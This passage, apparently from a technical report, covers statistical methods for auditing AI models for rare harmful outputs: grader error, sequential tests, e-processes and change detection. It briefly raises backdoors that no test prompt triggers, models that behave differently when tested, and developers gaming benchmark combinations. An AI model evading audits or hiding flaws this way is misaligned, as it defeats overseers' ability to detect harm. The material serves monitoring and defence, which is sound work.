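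The same gap appears when an attack fails. One failed attempt with the selective attack divides the odds of a flaw by nine, while five failed attempts with the indiscriminate attack divide them by only 7.6. A fixed benchmark needs roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to match the single selective attempt, if flawed models fail on 0.1% of prompts and sound models on 0.05%. Kaur chose the attacks' success rates for illustration and did not take them from tests of real attacks.

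To estimate the success rate on flawed models, auditors need a reference model they know has the flaw, and the estimate will be too high if the model under audit behaves differently when tested. The rate on clean models is even harder to estimate. Auditors must also count attempts correctly. If an expert sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, that counts as one attempt, and a second attempt means starting again with a different operator.

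### Escalating on any failure

If clean models never fail, the obvious trigger for escalation is any failure. With 2,300 prompts per model, this trigger would find nine of the ten flawed models and raise no false alarms.

But in practice, another language model has to grade the 2.3 million answers. Suppose this grader wrongly marks one safe answer in 1,000 as a failure. A clean model then gets at least one mark with probability 1 − 0.999²³⁰⁰, or about 90%. The trigger would escalate about 890 clean models along with nearly all the flawed ones. Only 1.1% of its alarms would be correct, which is only slightly better than picking models at random.

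Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the general relation between the true failure rate p and the rate at which a grader marks failures:

marked rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · p.

TPR is the share of real failures that the grader marks, and FPR is the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as failures. If the grader catches every real failure, it marks 0.2% of the flawed models' answers and 0.1% of the clean models' answers. Over 2,300 answers, a flawed model would average 4.6 marks and a clean one 2.3. Raising the threshold to six marks would cut the false-alarm rate to 3%, but sensitivity would drop to 31%. To recover 90% sensitivity with a false-alarm rate of about 4%, the auditors would need around 13,000 prompts per model and a threshold of 20 marks.

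Even that works only if the grader's error rate is the same for every model. If one developer's clean models phrase refusals unusually and the grader wrongly marks 0.15% of their answers, nearly half of those models will reach 20 marks.

Feng and colleagues estimate the grader's error rates from a small set of human-labelled answers, then adjust the threshold to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. One of their examples uses 100 human labels, 10,000 machine-graded answers and a permitted failure rate of 25%. The correction works much better for common failures than for rare ones. If the grader's true false positive rate is 0.1%, an estimate from even 3,000 hand-checked safe answers has a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points, more than half the gap between clean and flawed models.

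For rare failures, it is better to have a person read every marked answer before the trigger counts it. One round of testing would produce about 2,300 wrong marks and 23 real failures. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 190 hours, which is little work compared with hundreds of unnecessary investigations. If the readers made no mistakes, the false alarms would disappear and sensitivity would be 90% again. If they wrongly confirmed one bad mark in 100, the programme would still have about 23 false alarms and nine correct ones.

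Confirmation cannot recover failures that the grader missed, because nobody reads the answers it passed. A grader that catches 80% of real failures lowers the sensitivity of the 2,300-prompt test to 84%. Confirmation also does not help if acceptable models sometimes fail. If they fail once in 10,000 requests, about a fifth of them will have at least one real failure in 2,300 prompts, and careful readers will confirm it. Escalating on any failure therefore suits only behaviour that auditors would not accept from any model, however rarely it occurred.

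### Prompts that fail together

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes independent prompts, but real benchmarks often contain families of prompts that reword the same request. Kaur uses a standard correction for the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would carry as much information:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 2,300 prompts come in families of 25 with ρ = 0.1, the effective sample is about 680, which suggests a sensitivity of 49% instead of 90%. Kaur calls this a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from family to family. That model gives about 68%, and the auditors would need some 4,700 prompts to get back to 90%. If all 25 versions always gave the same result, the 2,300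 prompts would be worth only 92, and the test would miss the flawed model nine times out of ten.

The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 is Kaur's example of the confusion this can cause. The card reports harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The four cases therefore give a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, which doesn't measure how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

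The prompts also need to resemble the ones the model will receive in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 ordinary user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The rule of three gives no upper bound on the rate of failures that occur only on kinds of request that were not tested. The comparison does not show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, since Kaur had no large collection of attacks to compare them with.

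### Searching where failures cluster

When failures cluster, testing randomly sampled prompts works less well, but a targeted search works better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three language models on school maths problems whose names and numbers could be changed. In one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their method starts with random versions of a problem, shifts towards the values that produced failures, and gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for the biased sampling. In the best case, random sampling would have needed 156 times as many answers to reach the same precision.

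The method requires only query access and a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. But it learns from failures, so if the early rounds contain none, it keeps sampling at random. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use near misses to reduce the number of tests needed. To estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes more than 6,000 tokens (word fragments) in reply to a short, artificial prompt, they sent 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest replies. They varied those prompts to get a new set of 1,000 and again kept the top tenth. After three rounds, about 23% of the replies passed 6,000 tokens, so the estimated rate was 0.1³ × 0.23, or about one in 4,300. This took 3,700 queries. At that rate, the same number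 of random prompts would be expected to produce less than one such reply.

The method works because length varies by degree, so it can follow near misses. A backdoor triggered only by an exact phrase gives it no near misses to follow. The method's prompts are also strings of fragments that few people would type, so Eshra and colleagues do not present the result as a rate for ordinary use.

### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

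A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one test and a harmful answer in the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually pass a single test, but auditors who measure that probability learn how often the prompt would fail if the test were repeated.

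Jones and colleagues use these near-failures to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set. They convert each elicitation probability q to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), and take the ten highest scores. For the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly along a straight line:

ln P(ψ > s) ≈ a·s + b.

The method fits a line, with parameters a and b, to the ten scores and extends it. A test of 1,000 prompts shows the score that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds, and the extended line predicts the score that one in 100,000 will exceed.

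They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true elicitation probability. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which requires log-probabilities and therefore grey-box access. With query access alone, auditors have to sample each prompt repeatedly. Jones and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with at least 100 answers per prompt. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones, but attackers can easily write prompts that don't.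 The line is also fitted to ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can skew it.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure by sampling from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does, the estimate from k answers is

(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

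where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it once in ten. Then 500 answers from the altered model contain about 50 harmful ones, each counts as a thousandth of a failure, and the estimate comes out at one in 10,000. The same number of answers from the original would probably contain none.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built their altered models by steering. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, then added it to the activations as the model generated text. They tuned the strength of this change to keep the altered model close enough to the original for stable estimates. On the 313 StrongREJECT requests and five small open models, their estimates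 broadly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Testing only one answer per request can also miss most failures. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but over 10,000 ordinary random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Each estimate applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 ways without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewrite raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The grader's mistakes also affect the estimates, and comparison runs of 10,000 samples cannot confirm estimates much below one in 10,000.

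Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further by training the altered model's weights to produce the rare event. On two small models, they estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. For the simplest events, with probabilities below one in ten million, they needed on average over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling, training included. They used events such as a particular token appearing in the output so that they could know the true rates. Such events are much easier to define than harmful advice.

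The main danger is underestimating the failure rate. If the altered model learns only some of the ways to fail, the samples will rarely include the others, and Yang and colleagues show that the usual checks on the sampling weights can miss the problem. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a more obvious underestimate in small models, where methods that searched for prompts leading to a rare output often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Their own method works on the model's activations and mostly avoids this, but its estimates depend on how well it models the activations that ordinary prompts produce.

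All three approaches need access to the model's internals, so auditors with only query access cannot use them to decide whether to escalate. A developer could run them and report the prompts with the highest estimated failure rates. The auditors could then check part of the report by ordinary sampling, since a prompt that fails once in 1,000 tries on average has about a 90% chance of failing at least once in 2,300 tries. This check would not cover prompts the developer left out.

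## Testing repeatedly without piling up false alarms

The invented programme tests every model once a month. If each monthly test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and uses fresh prompts, so that the results are independent, the probability that a clean model raises at least one alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

About 455 of the 990 clean models would go to deep investigation at some point in the year.

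The auditors could make each test stricter. A monthly false-alarm rate of 0.43% keeps the yearly rate at 5%, and a threshold of 13 failures in the 500-prompt test stays below that monthly rate. This threshold catches 74% of flawed models in any one month and 93% within two months. But this method doesn't count failures from earlier months. A model with nine failures every month would never reach the threshold, even though 108 failures in 6,000 prompts is far more than the 60 expected at the 1% limit.

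Pooling all the answers so far and recalculating the p-value each month still lets false alarms build up. If auditors keep testing until the p-value looks bad, a practice called optional stopping, they give a clean model many chances to fail by chance. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials of a treatment that did nothing, checking the accumulating data 20 times against a 2.5% significance level. The treatment passed in 14.8% of the trials, compared with about 40% if the 20 tests had been independent. False alarms build up more slowly with pooled data because the results overlap. But Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that anyone who keeps checking a p-value indefinitely is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

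### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, allows a check after every answer. It compares two specific hypotheses, here a clean model that fails on 1% of prompts and a flawed one that fails on 3%. The auditors start a score at zero and add the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each answer:

failure: ln(0.03 / 0.01) ≈ +1.10  pass: ln(0.97 / 0.99) ≈ −0.0204.

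The auditors also choose a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β. After each answer, they escalate if the score is at least ln[(1 − β)/α], stop testing if it is at most ln[β/(1 − α)], and otherwise send another prompt. With α = 1% and β = 10%, the thresholds are ln 90 ≈ 4.50 and ln 0.101 ≈ −2.29.

The upper threshold limits false alarms because any sequence of answers that reaches it is at least 90 times as probable from a flawed model as from a clean one. If 90% of flawed models reach the threshold, at most 1% of clean models will.

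Four failures in a row bring the score to 4.39, just short of escalation, and a fifth brings it to 5.49. A model with five failures can also have up to 48 passes and still reach the escalation threshold, so any model that fails five times in its first 53 prompts is escalated. A model that never fails reaches the lower threshold after 113 passes. It takes about 54 passes to offset each failure, so a model with one early failure needs about 168 prompts to reach the lower threshold.

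On average, the test takes about 240 prompts for a clean model at the 1% limit and about 320 for a flawed one. A fixed-length test needs about 590 prompts to keep both error rates within the same limits. One round of the whole programme would take about 245,000 prompts instead of 590,000.

The test saves fewer prompts when a model's failure rate lies between the two hypothesized rates. If a model fails 1.8% of the time, its score barely drifts up or down on average, so the test takes about 500 prompts on average and occasionally far more. The auditors therefore need to set a maximum length and a rule for tests that reach it without a decision. The usefulness of the lower threshold also depends on whether 3% is the right failure rate to test for. A model that gives dangerous help once in 1,000 requests has an 89% chance of passing 113 prompts in a row.

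### Betting against a clean model

Another way to understand the score, before taking logarithms, is as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on each prompt that the model will fail. A failure multiplies the money by 3, and a pass multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the model fails exactly 1% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99) = 1,

so the game is fair. Against a model that fails less often, the gambler loses money on average. The average grows only if the model fails on more than 1% of prompts.

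Statisticians call such a score an e-value if it is never negative and its average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running score that keeps this property no matter when the auditors stop, even if they choose the moment by looking at the results. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits how often a clean model can ever produce a high score:

P(Eₙ ≥ 1/α for any n) ≤ α.

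A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and plans to quit at $100 can't end up with more than $1 on average. The gambler can therefore ever reach $100 on at most 1% of clean models, because a larger share would push the average above $1.

Auditors escalate when the score reaches 1/α. With α = 1% the threshold is 100, so five failures in a row trigger escalation (a score of 243) but four do not (81). A flawed model takes about 380 prompts on average to reach the threshold. Of the 990 clean models, no more than about ten should ever raise an alarm, however long testing continues, as long as the models do not change. Auditors can stop testing a model early to save prompts, since this cannot add false alarms.

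*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examines whether a gateway, a service that passes queries on to AI models, secretly sends some of them to a different model from the one advertised. When 30% of queries were diverted, a betting test at the 5% level needed about 28 queries on average to detect a model of a different size from the same family, and about 68 to detect an unrelated model. It caught both more than 99% of the time. When only a sampling setting differed, the test raised an alarm in about 1% of runs and otherwise reached the 200-query limit without a decision. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language-model benchmarks, likewise notes that the savings from sequential testing depend on how difficult the comparison is.

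The size of the bets affects how often the test detects a real effect, but not its guarantee against false alarms. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trials of an effective treatment, the best bet size detected the effect 72% of the time. A bet about a third as large detected it 12% of the time, and one about 60% larger detected it 59% of the time. In the audit, bets designed for a 3% failure rate are poor at detecting milder flaws. If the model fails on 2% of prompts, the logarithm of the score grows half as fast as it would with bets designed for 2%. At 1.8% or below it tends to shrink, although such a model is still flawed by the programme's definition. Auditors can reduce this problem by splitting the starting dollar among bets of several sizes, which preserves the guarantee because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. They can also adjust each bet based on earlier answers,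 provided they set it before they see the next one. This flexibility suits audits in which people choose prompts as they go. Researchers have tried e-processes in such audits and on AI graders whose standards may drift.

The guarantee depends on every bet being fair given everything the auditors have already seen. Reusing the same prompts breaks this condition. Suppose a clean model happens to fail on 12 of the 500 prompts, and the auditors send it the same 500 the next month. After the first month, its score is about 25. If it fails on the same 12 again, the score is multiplied by 25 again, to about 625. That is well over the threshold, although the auditors have learned almost nothing new. Reworded versions of one prompt cause the same problem within a single month. Auditors can avoid both problems by drawing fresh prompts and placing only one bet on each family of similar prompts.

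### Fixing the looks in advance

Auditors can get more sensitivity from the same number of prompts if they know when they will check the results. A group-sequential design schedules the looks before testing starts and sets a threshold for each, so that all the looks together stay within the cap on false alarms. An alpha-spending function specifies how much of that cap the design may have used by each stage. The O'Brien–Fleming version uses very little early on, so an early alarm requires extreme results, while Pocock's is about equally strict at every look. According to *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026), these remain the default in clinical trials and at large technology firms, although they are heuristics and not optimal designs. Vaccine safety programmes, which repeatedly check accumulating health records, face the same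 choice of method.

Sokolova and Sokolov compared the approaches in simulated trials with up to 200 patients in each of two groups and a 2.5% cap on false alarms.

| Method | Looks | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated p-values, uncorrected | 20 | 14.8% | 93.3% |
| Group-sequential | 20 | 2.5% | 86.1% |
| E-process | 20 | 1.2% | 72.3% |
| Group-sequential | 5 | 2.5% | 87.0% |
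| E-process | 5 | 0.8% | 68.6% |

The e-process was 14 to 18 percentage points less sensitive than the group-sequential design. Its false-alarm rate was less than half the allowed rate, because Ville's inequality limits false alarms across all possible looks, including those that never took place. The gap in sensitivity almost disappeared for large effects. In one setting with five looks, the e-process detected 97.8% of effects and the group-sequential design detected 99.9%.

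Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the ranking reverses when the data are checked after every pair of patients, with the e-process reaching 75% sensitivity and the group-sequential design only 10%. This result is doubtful because the group-sequential thresholds were not working as intended. Their false-alarm rate was 4.3%, well over the 2.5% limit. Frequent checks do not have to reduce sensitivity so much, since *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) cites a proof that for every group-sequential test there is a fully sequential one that can stop sooner.

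Other comparisons also show that anytime-valid tests, which allow a check at any moment, are less sensitive than fixed-size tests at the same sample size. In an example from *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a fixed-size test needed 2,676 observations to reach 95% sensitivity, while an anytime-valid test had 73% with the same number. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) finds that anytime-valid tests need a larger maximum sample for the same sensitivity but often stop well before reaching that maximum.

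A clinical trial has to accept this loss of sensitivity because it can recruit only so many patients, but auditors can usually send more prompts. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) points out that alpha-spending requires a maximum sample size, while an anytime-valid test can continue indefinitely and will eventually detect any effect at least as large as the one it was designed for. For routine tests on an automated schedule, the loss therefore mostly adds to computing costs. It matters more if experts have to grade the answers.

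Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, offer a way to stop early while keeping most of the sensitivity of a fixed test. After each result, they calculate the probability that the full test would end in a rejection, assuming the null hypothesis holds for the remaining results, and they stop if this probability is high enough. In the 500-prompt test with a threshold of 11 failures, the probability starts at 1.3% for a model at the 1% limit. By Ville's argument, it can reach 50% for at most 2.6% of such models. The auditors could escalate at 50% without waiting for the remaining prompts, but this would raise the cap on false alarms from 1.3% to 2.6%.

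For the invented programme, a group-sequential design would suit twelve monthly looks at an unchanging model. But a serious incident or a regulator's question could easily lead to an unscheduled look, so an e-process seems safer unless the auditors can commit to a timetable.

### Watching a model that may change

An e-process is slow to detect a flaw that develops in a previously clean model. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts for six months and then, after an update, on 3%. Over the first 3,000 prompts, the score typically falls to about one trillionth of its starting value. After the update, it needs about 2,500 prompts, or five months, to recover and reach the alarm threshold. An e-process started on the day of the update would need about 380.

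Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that auditors of a deployed system should ask whether its behaviour has changed. User prompts, retrieved documents and refusal rules can all shift even if the model stays the same. The task is then to detect a change at an unknown time, which two classic statistics can do.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, uses Wald's score but never lets it fall below zero:

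Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ),

where zₜ is +1.10 for a failure and −0.0204 for a pass. A long run of good behaviour therefore cannot build up credit against later failures. The auditors escalate when Cₜ reaches a threshold h.

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic starts at zero and uses the likelihood ratio Λₜ of each answer (3 for a failure, about 0.98 for a pass):

Rₜ = (Rₜ₋₁ + 1) · Λₜ.

In betting terms, a new gambler arrives with $1 before every prompt, and Rₜ is the total money all the gamblers hold. CUSUM tracks only the richest gambler's money. After n prompts the gamblers have brought in $n, and if the model is at the 1% limit, they still hold $n on average. In that case, Rₜ takes at least A prompts on average to reach a threshold A, as *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) explains.

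Both statistics will eventually raise a false alarm on any clean model that sometimes fails. Their designers therefore specify the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, and try to minimise the detection delay, the time between a real change and the alarm. At 500 prompts a month, a threshold of A = 600,000 gives an average of at least 100 years to a false alarm for each clean model, or at most about ten false alarms a year among 990 clean models. If the failure rate rose from 1% to 3%, detection would take roughly 600 to 700 prompts, or about six weeks. Raising A tenfold would cut the false alarms to about one a year and add only about 175 prompts to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of A.

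The average time to a false alarm can hide many early ones. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a rule that raises its alarm at either the first or the seventh observation, with equal probability. The average is four, but half of all clean runs end in a false alarm at the first observation. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule cannot behave this way because it is an e-detector, a class of methods for which Ramdas shows that the probability of a false alarm by time t is at most t/A. With A = 600,000, no more than 1% of clean models would raise a false alarm in the first year. *E-detectors* (2022), which introduced the class, builds versions of both classic statistics from e-processes, so auditors do not need exact probabilities for the model's behaviour before and after the change.

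If even an eventual false alarm is unacceptable, auditors can cap the probability of ever having one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) does this by giving later gamblers less money, so that their stakes total at most $1. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, gives the gambler who arrives at step s a stake of 1/[s(s + 1)]. The gamblers' combined wealth is then an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies. But late changes take much more evidence to detect. With a 1% lifetime cap, the monitor in the example would need roughly 1,200 prompts to detect the update after six months, about twice as many as with the Shiryaev–Roberts rule.

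Farran tested a monitor of this kind on simulated data, with the chance of a false alarm capped at 5%. It raised false alarms in 3.8% of runs and took an average of 77 observations to detect an abrupt change. ADWIN, an established detector without a lifetime guarantee on false alarms, raised them in 0.9% of runs and took an average of 27 observations. But that 0.9% covers only the 2,500 observations before the change, and ADWIN's false alarms would accumulate over a longer period. Four of the other six detectors, run with their default settings, raised false alarms in about 90% of runs or more.

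Monitoring over time does not help detect a backdoor that no test prompt triggers. Song (2026) proves in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* that the same limit applies to any change that does not alter the distribution of the measurements.

### Why zero false alarms can be too few

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tried three thresholds for a CUSUM monitor on models that predict medical risks for simulated patients. The monitor tracked the gap in the models' error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. Halfway through each of 48 runs, the researchers made the models worse at recognising high-risk patients in the second group. Each observation covered 1,200 patients, and the thresholds were multiples of the normal variation between observations.

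| Threshold | False alarms | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59 | 41 of 48 | 1.46 windows | 10 windows |
| 6 | 27 | 40 of 48 | 2.50 windows | 21 windows |
| 8 | 11 | 38 of 48 | 2.87 windows | 52 windows |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 removed four-fifths of the false alarms, but the monitor caught three fewer changes and its average delay nearly doubled. These averages understate the delay because they leave out changes the monitor never caught.

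In a smaller set of six runs, the strictest threshold eliminated false alarms. It detected the same four changes as the loosest threshold, but the average delay rose from 1.25 windows to 5.25. The strict monitor avoided one false alarm per run but let the faulty model assess about 4,800 more patients before each detection. If a false alarm takes a few hours to check, avoiding it isn't worth that delay. However, six runs are too few to estimate the delay precisely. Every run also contained a real change, and a strict threshold would look better if only 1% of runs did.

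The errors were also unevenly spread across the three random seeds that Roy and colleagues used to generate their patients. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one seed and seven of the eight missed changes from another. A threshold that works for one population can fail in another with a different baseline, so AI auditors would probably need to calibrate their monitor separately for each kind of model and product.

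### After a cleared alarm

Suppose a model's score passes 100, and the auditors open a deep investigation and conclude that the model is clean. They then have to restart the monitor with a score of 1 and new prompts, because the old score is still at or near the threshold and one more failure might trigger another investigation. If the investigation traced the alarm to a lasting cause, such as a grader that misreads the model's refusals, they also have to fix that cause, or the new score will climb for the same reason.

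Each restart gives the model another chance to raise a false alarm. With a 1% cap on each run of the monitor, the first two runs together could have a false-alarm probability of nearly 2%, and endless restarts would make repeated false alarms possible. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, notes that the guarantee covers only one run at a time, and that lifetime control requires dividing the allowance among the restarts, for example in proportion to 1/r² for run r. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) uses a series of this kind to limit false alarms over all possible restart times:

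αᵣ = 6α / (π²r²).

These allowances never add up to more than α, however long the series continues. With a lifetime cap of 1%, the first run of the monitor gets 0.61%, the second 0.15% and the third 0.07%. The score needed for escalation rises from 164 to 658 and then to 1,480. For a model that fails 3% of the time, the second run needs about 105 more prompts than the first, and the third about 170 more than the first.

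That drawback is modest, but it affects the models that have already looked suspicious. If the deep investigation missed a real flaw, the cleared model would be harder to escalate than one that had never raised an alarm. The auditors could instead keep the same threshold after every restart and limit the rate of false alarms. Ramdas shows that if a monitor raises on average no more than λ false alarms per unit of time, no matter when one stops counting, the average time to the j-th false alarm is at least j/λ. At one false alarm per model per century, the 990 clean models would produce about ten a year, including those after restarts. A programme with a yearly budget for investigations probably needs this kind of limit more than a lifetime guarantee, which matters most when a single false alarm would do a developer lasting harm.

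## Testing on many benchmarks at once

The invented programme gives every model 40 benchmarks in each round. If the auditors test each benchmark at a 5% false-alarm rate and the results are independent, the probability that a clean model is flagged on at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

Escalating on any flag would send about 860 of the 990 clean models to deep investigation after one round, and nearly all of them within a year. A clean model gets two flags per round on average, so one flag is almost no evidence of a flaw.

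The auditors need one correction for deciding whether to escalate and another for deciding where to look. The decision to escalate depends on whether anything is wrong with the model, which requires one overall test of all 40 results. Once an investigation is open, the auditors need to know which benchmarks show the problem.

### Is anything wrong with the model?

An overall test starts from the global null hypothesis that the model is clean on every benchmark. Suppose there are m = 40 benchmarks, each with 500 prompts and the same 1% limit on failures as before. The auditors calculate a p-value for each benchmark and sort the p-values from the smallest, p₍₁₎, to the largest, p₍₄₀₎. *An omnibus test for the global null hypothesis* (Futschik, Taus and Zehetmayer, 2017) compares several ways of combining such values.

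The Bonferroni test looks only at the smallest p-value and escalates if

p₍₁₎ ≤ α/m,

which is 0.05/40 = 0.00125 here. It works however the benchmarks depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of 40 things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

The Simes test can also trigger escalation when several p-values are fairly small. It does so if the kth-smallest of the m p-values, p₍ₖ₎, is at most kα/m for at least one k. With m = 40 and α = 0.05, for example, a tenth-smallest value of 0.0125 or less is enough.

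Fisher's method adds up the evidence from all the benchmarks:

T = −2 Σ ln pᵢ.

For a clean model with independent results, T follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m = 80 degrees of freedom, so T averages 80 and exceeds 101.9 5% of the time.

Higher criticism asks whether there are too many small p-values. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace the idea to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the gap between the observed and expected share of significant results in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin's version tries every cut-off and keeps the largest gap:

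HC = max √m · (i/m − p₍ᵢ₎) / √[p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)], for i from 1 to m/2.

The table compares the overall p-values that each method gives for two imaginary models, each tested on 40 benchmarks. Model A fails 14 times on one benchmark (p ≈ 0.0006), and Model B fails ten times on each of ten benchmarks (p ≈ 0.031 for each). Each model's p-values on the remaining benchmarks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

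| Method | Model A: one large anomaly | Model B: ten small anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | **0.026** | 1 |
| Simes | **0.026** | 0.12 |
| Fisher | 0.23 | **0.0008** |
| Higher criticism | **0.03** | **0.01** |

With a 5% cap, Bonferroni and Simes flag only model A, and Fisher flags only model B. Higher criticism flags both, but its result for model A depends entirely on one p-value. Donoho and Jin often recommend a variant that excludes p-values below 1/m, because the smallest ones make the statistic erratic. That variant misses model A. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) gives critical values only for 1,000 tests or more, so auditors with 40 benchmarks would have to simulate their own.

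The theoretical case for higher criticism is strongest when a few benchmarks are slightly off. Suppose a share m^(−β) of m benchmarks is anomalous, each shifted by √(2r ln m) standard deviations. Donoho and Jin prove that, as m grows, higher criticism detects the anomalies whenever any statistical test could. For β between 1/2 and 3/4, this requires r > β − 1/2, while Bonferroni requires r > (1 − √(1 − β))². With 40 benchmarks and β = 0.6, about four are anomalous, and the formulas give a minimum shift of 0.86 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.0 for Bonferroni. This advantage is small, and it may not hold at 40 benchmarks because the result is for very large m. Donoho and Jin's simulations used a million tests.

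Futschik and colleagues simulated 20 tests, which is closer to the size of an audit. They kept the total evidence constant, varied how many tests shared it, and recorded each method's lowest sensitivity. This was 28% for Bonferroni, 30% for Simes, 35% for Fisher, 40% for higher criticism and 50% for their own omnibus test. The omnibus test adds up −ln p for the smallest p-value, then for the two smallest, and so on, and uses whichever sum would be most unusual for a clean model.

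Another weakness of Fisher's method is that large p-values cancel out small ones in the sum. Most clean models probably fail on far fewer than 1% of requests, so their p-values are mostly large. If model B had only three failures on each of its 30 ordinary benchmarks, its Fisher p-value would rise from 0.0008 to 0.56, though higher criticism would still catch model B. A developer could exploit this weakness in Fisher's method by having the auditors include benchmarks that every model passes easily.

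Tests on language models show the same trade-off between concentrated and scattered evidence. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) had models rate 10,000 invented Indian personas on 82 questionnaire items, and looked for pairs of identities whose combined effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. They planted such effects in synthetic data to see which tests would find them. When the effects followed a pattern seen in real answers, a joint test of the whole profile found 84% of them and separate tests found 76%. When one item carried the whole effect, the joint test found 53% and the separate tests found 97%, although nearly half of the separate tests' flags were wrong.

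The choice of test therefore depends on the flaw. Fine-tuning that weakens refusals in general should have small effects on many benchmarks, while a narrow dangerous skill might show up on only one. Auditors who don't know what they are looking for would do best with the omnibus test or higher criticism, using a threshold simulated for the number of benchmarks they run.

### Which benchmarks show it?

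Statisticians use two measures of error for a set of tests. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, counted as zero when nothing is flagged. If auditors flag ten benchmarks and one flag is false, they have made a family-wise error, but the other nine flags are correct.

Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m and flags the k smallest p-values. The table shows both procedures applied to the eight worst results of an imaginary model, with α = 5%.

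| Rank | Failures in 500 | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.0002 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | Both |
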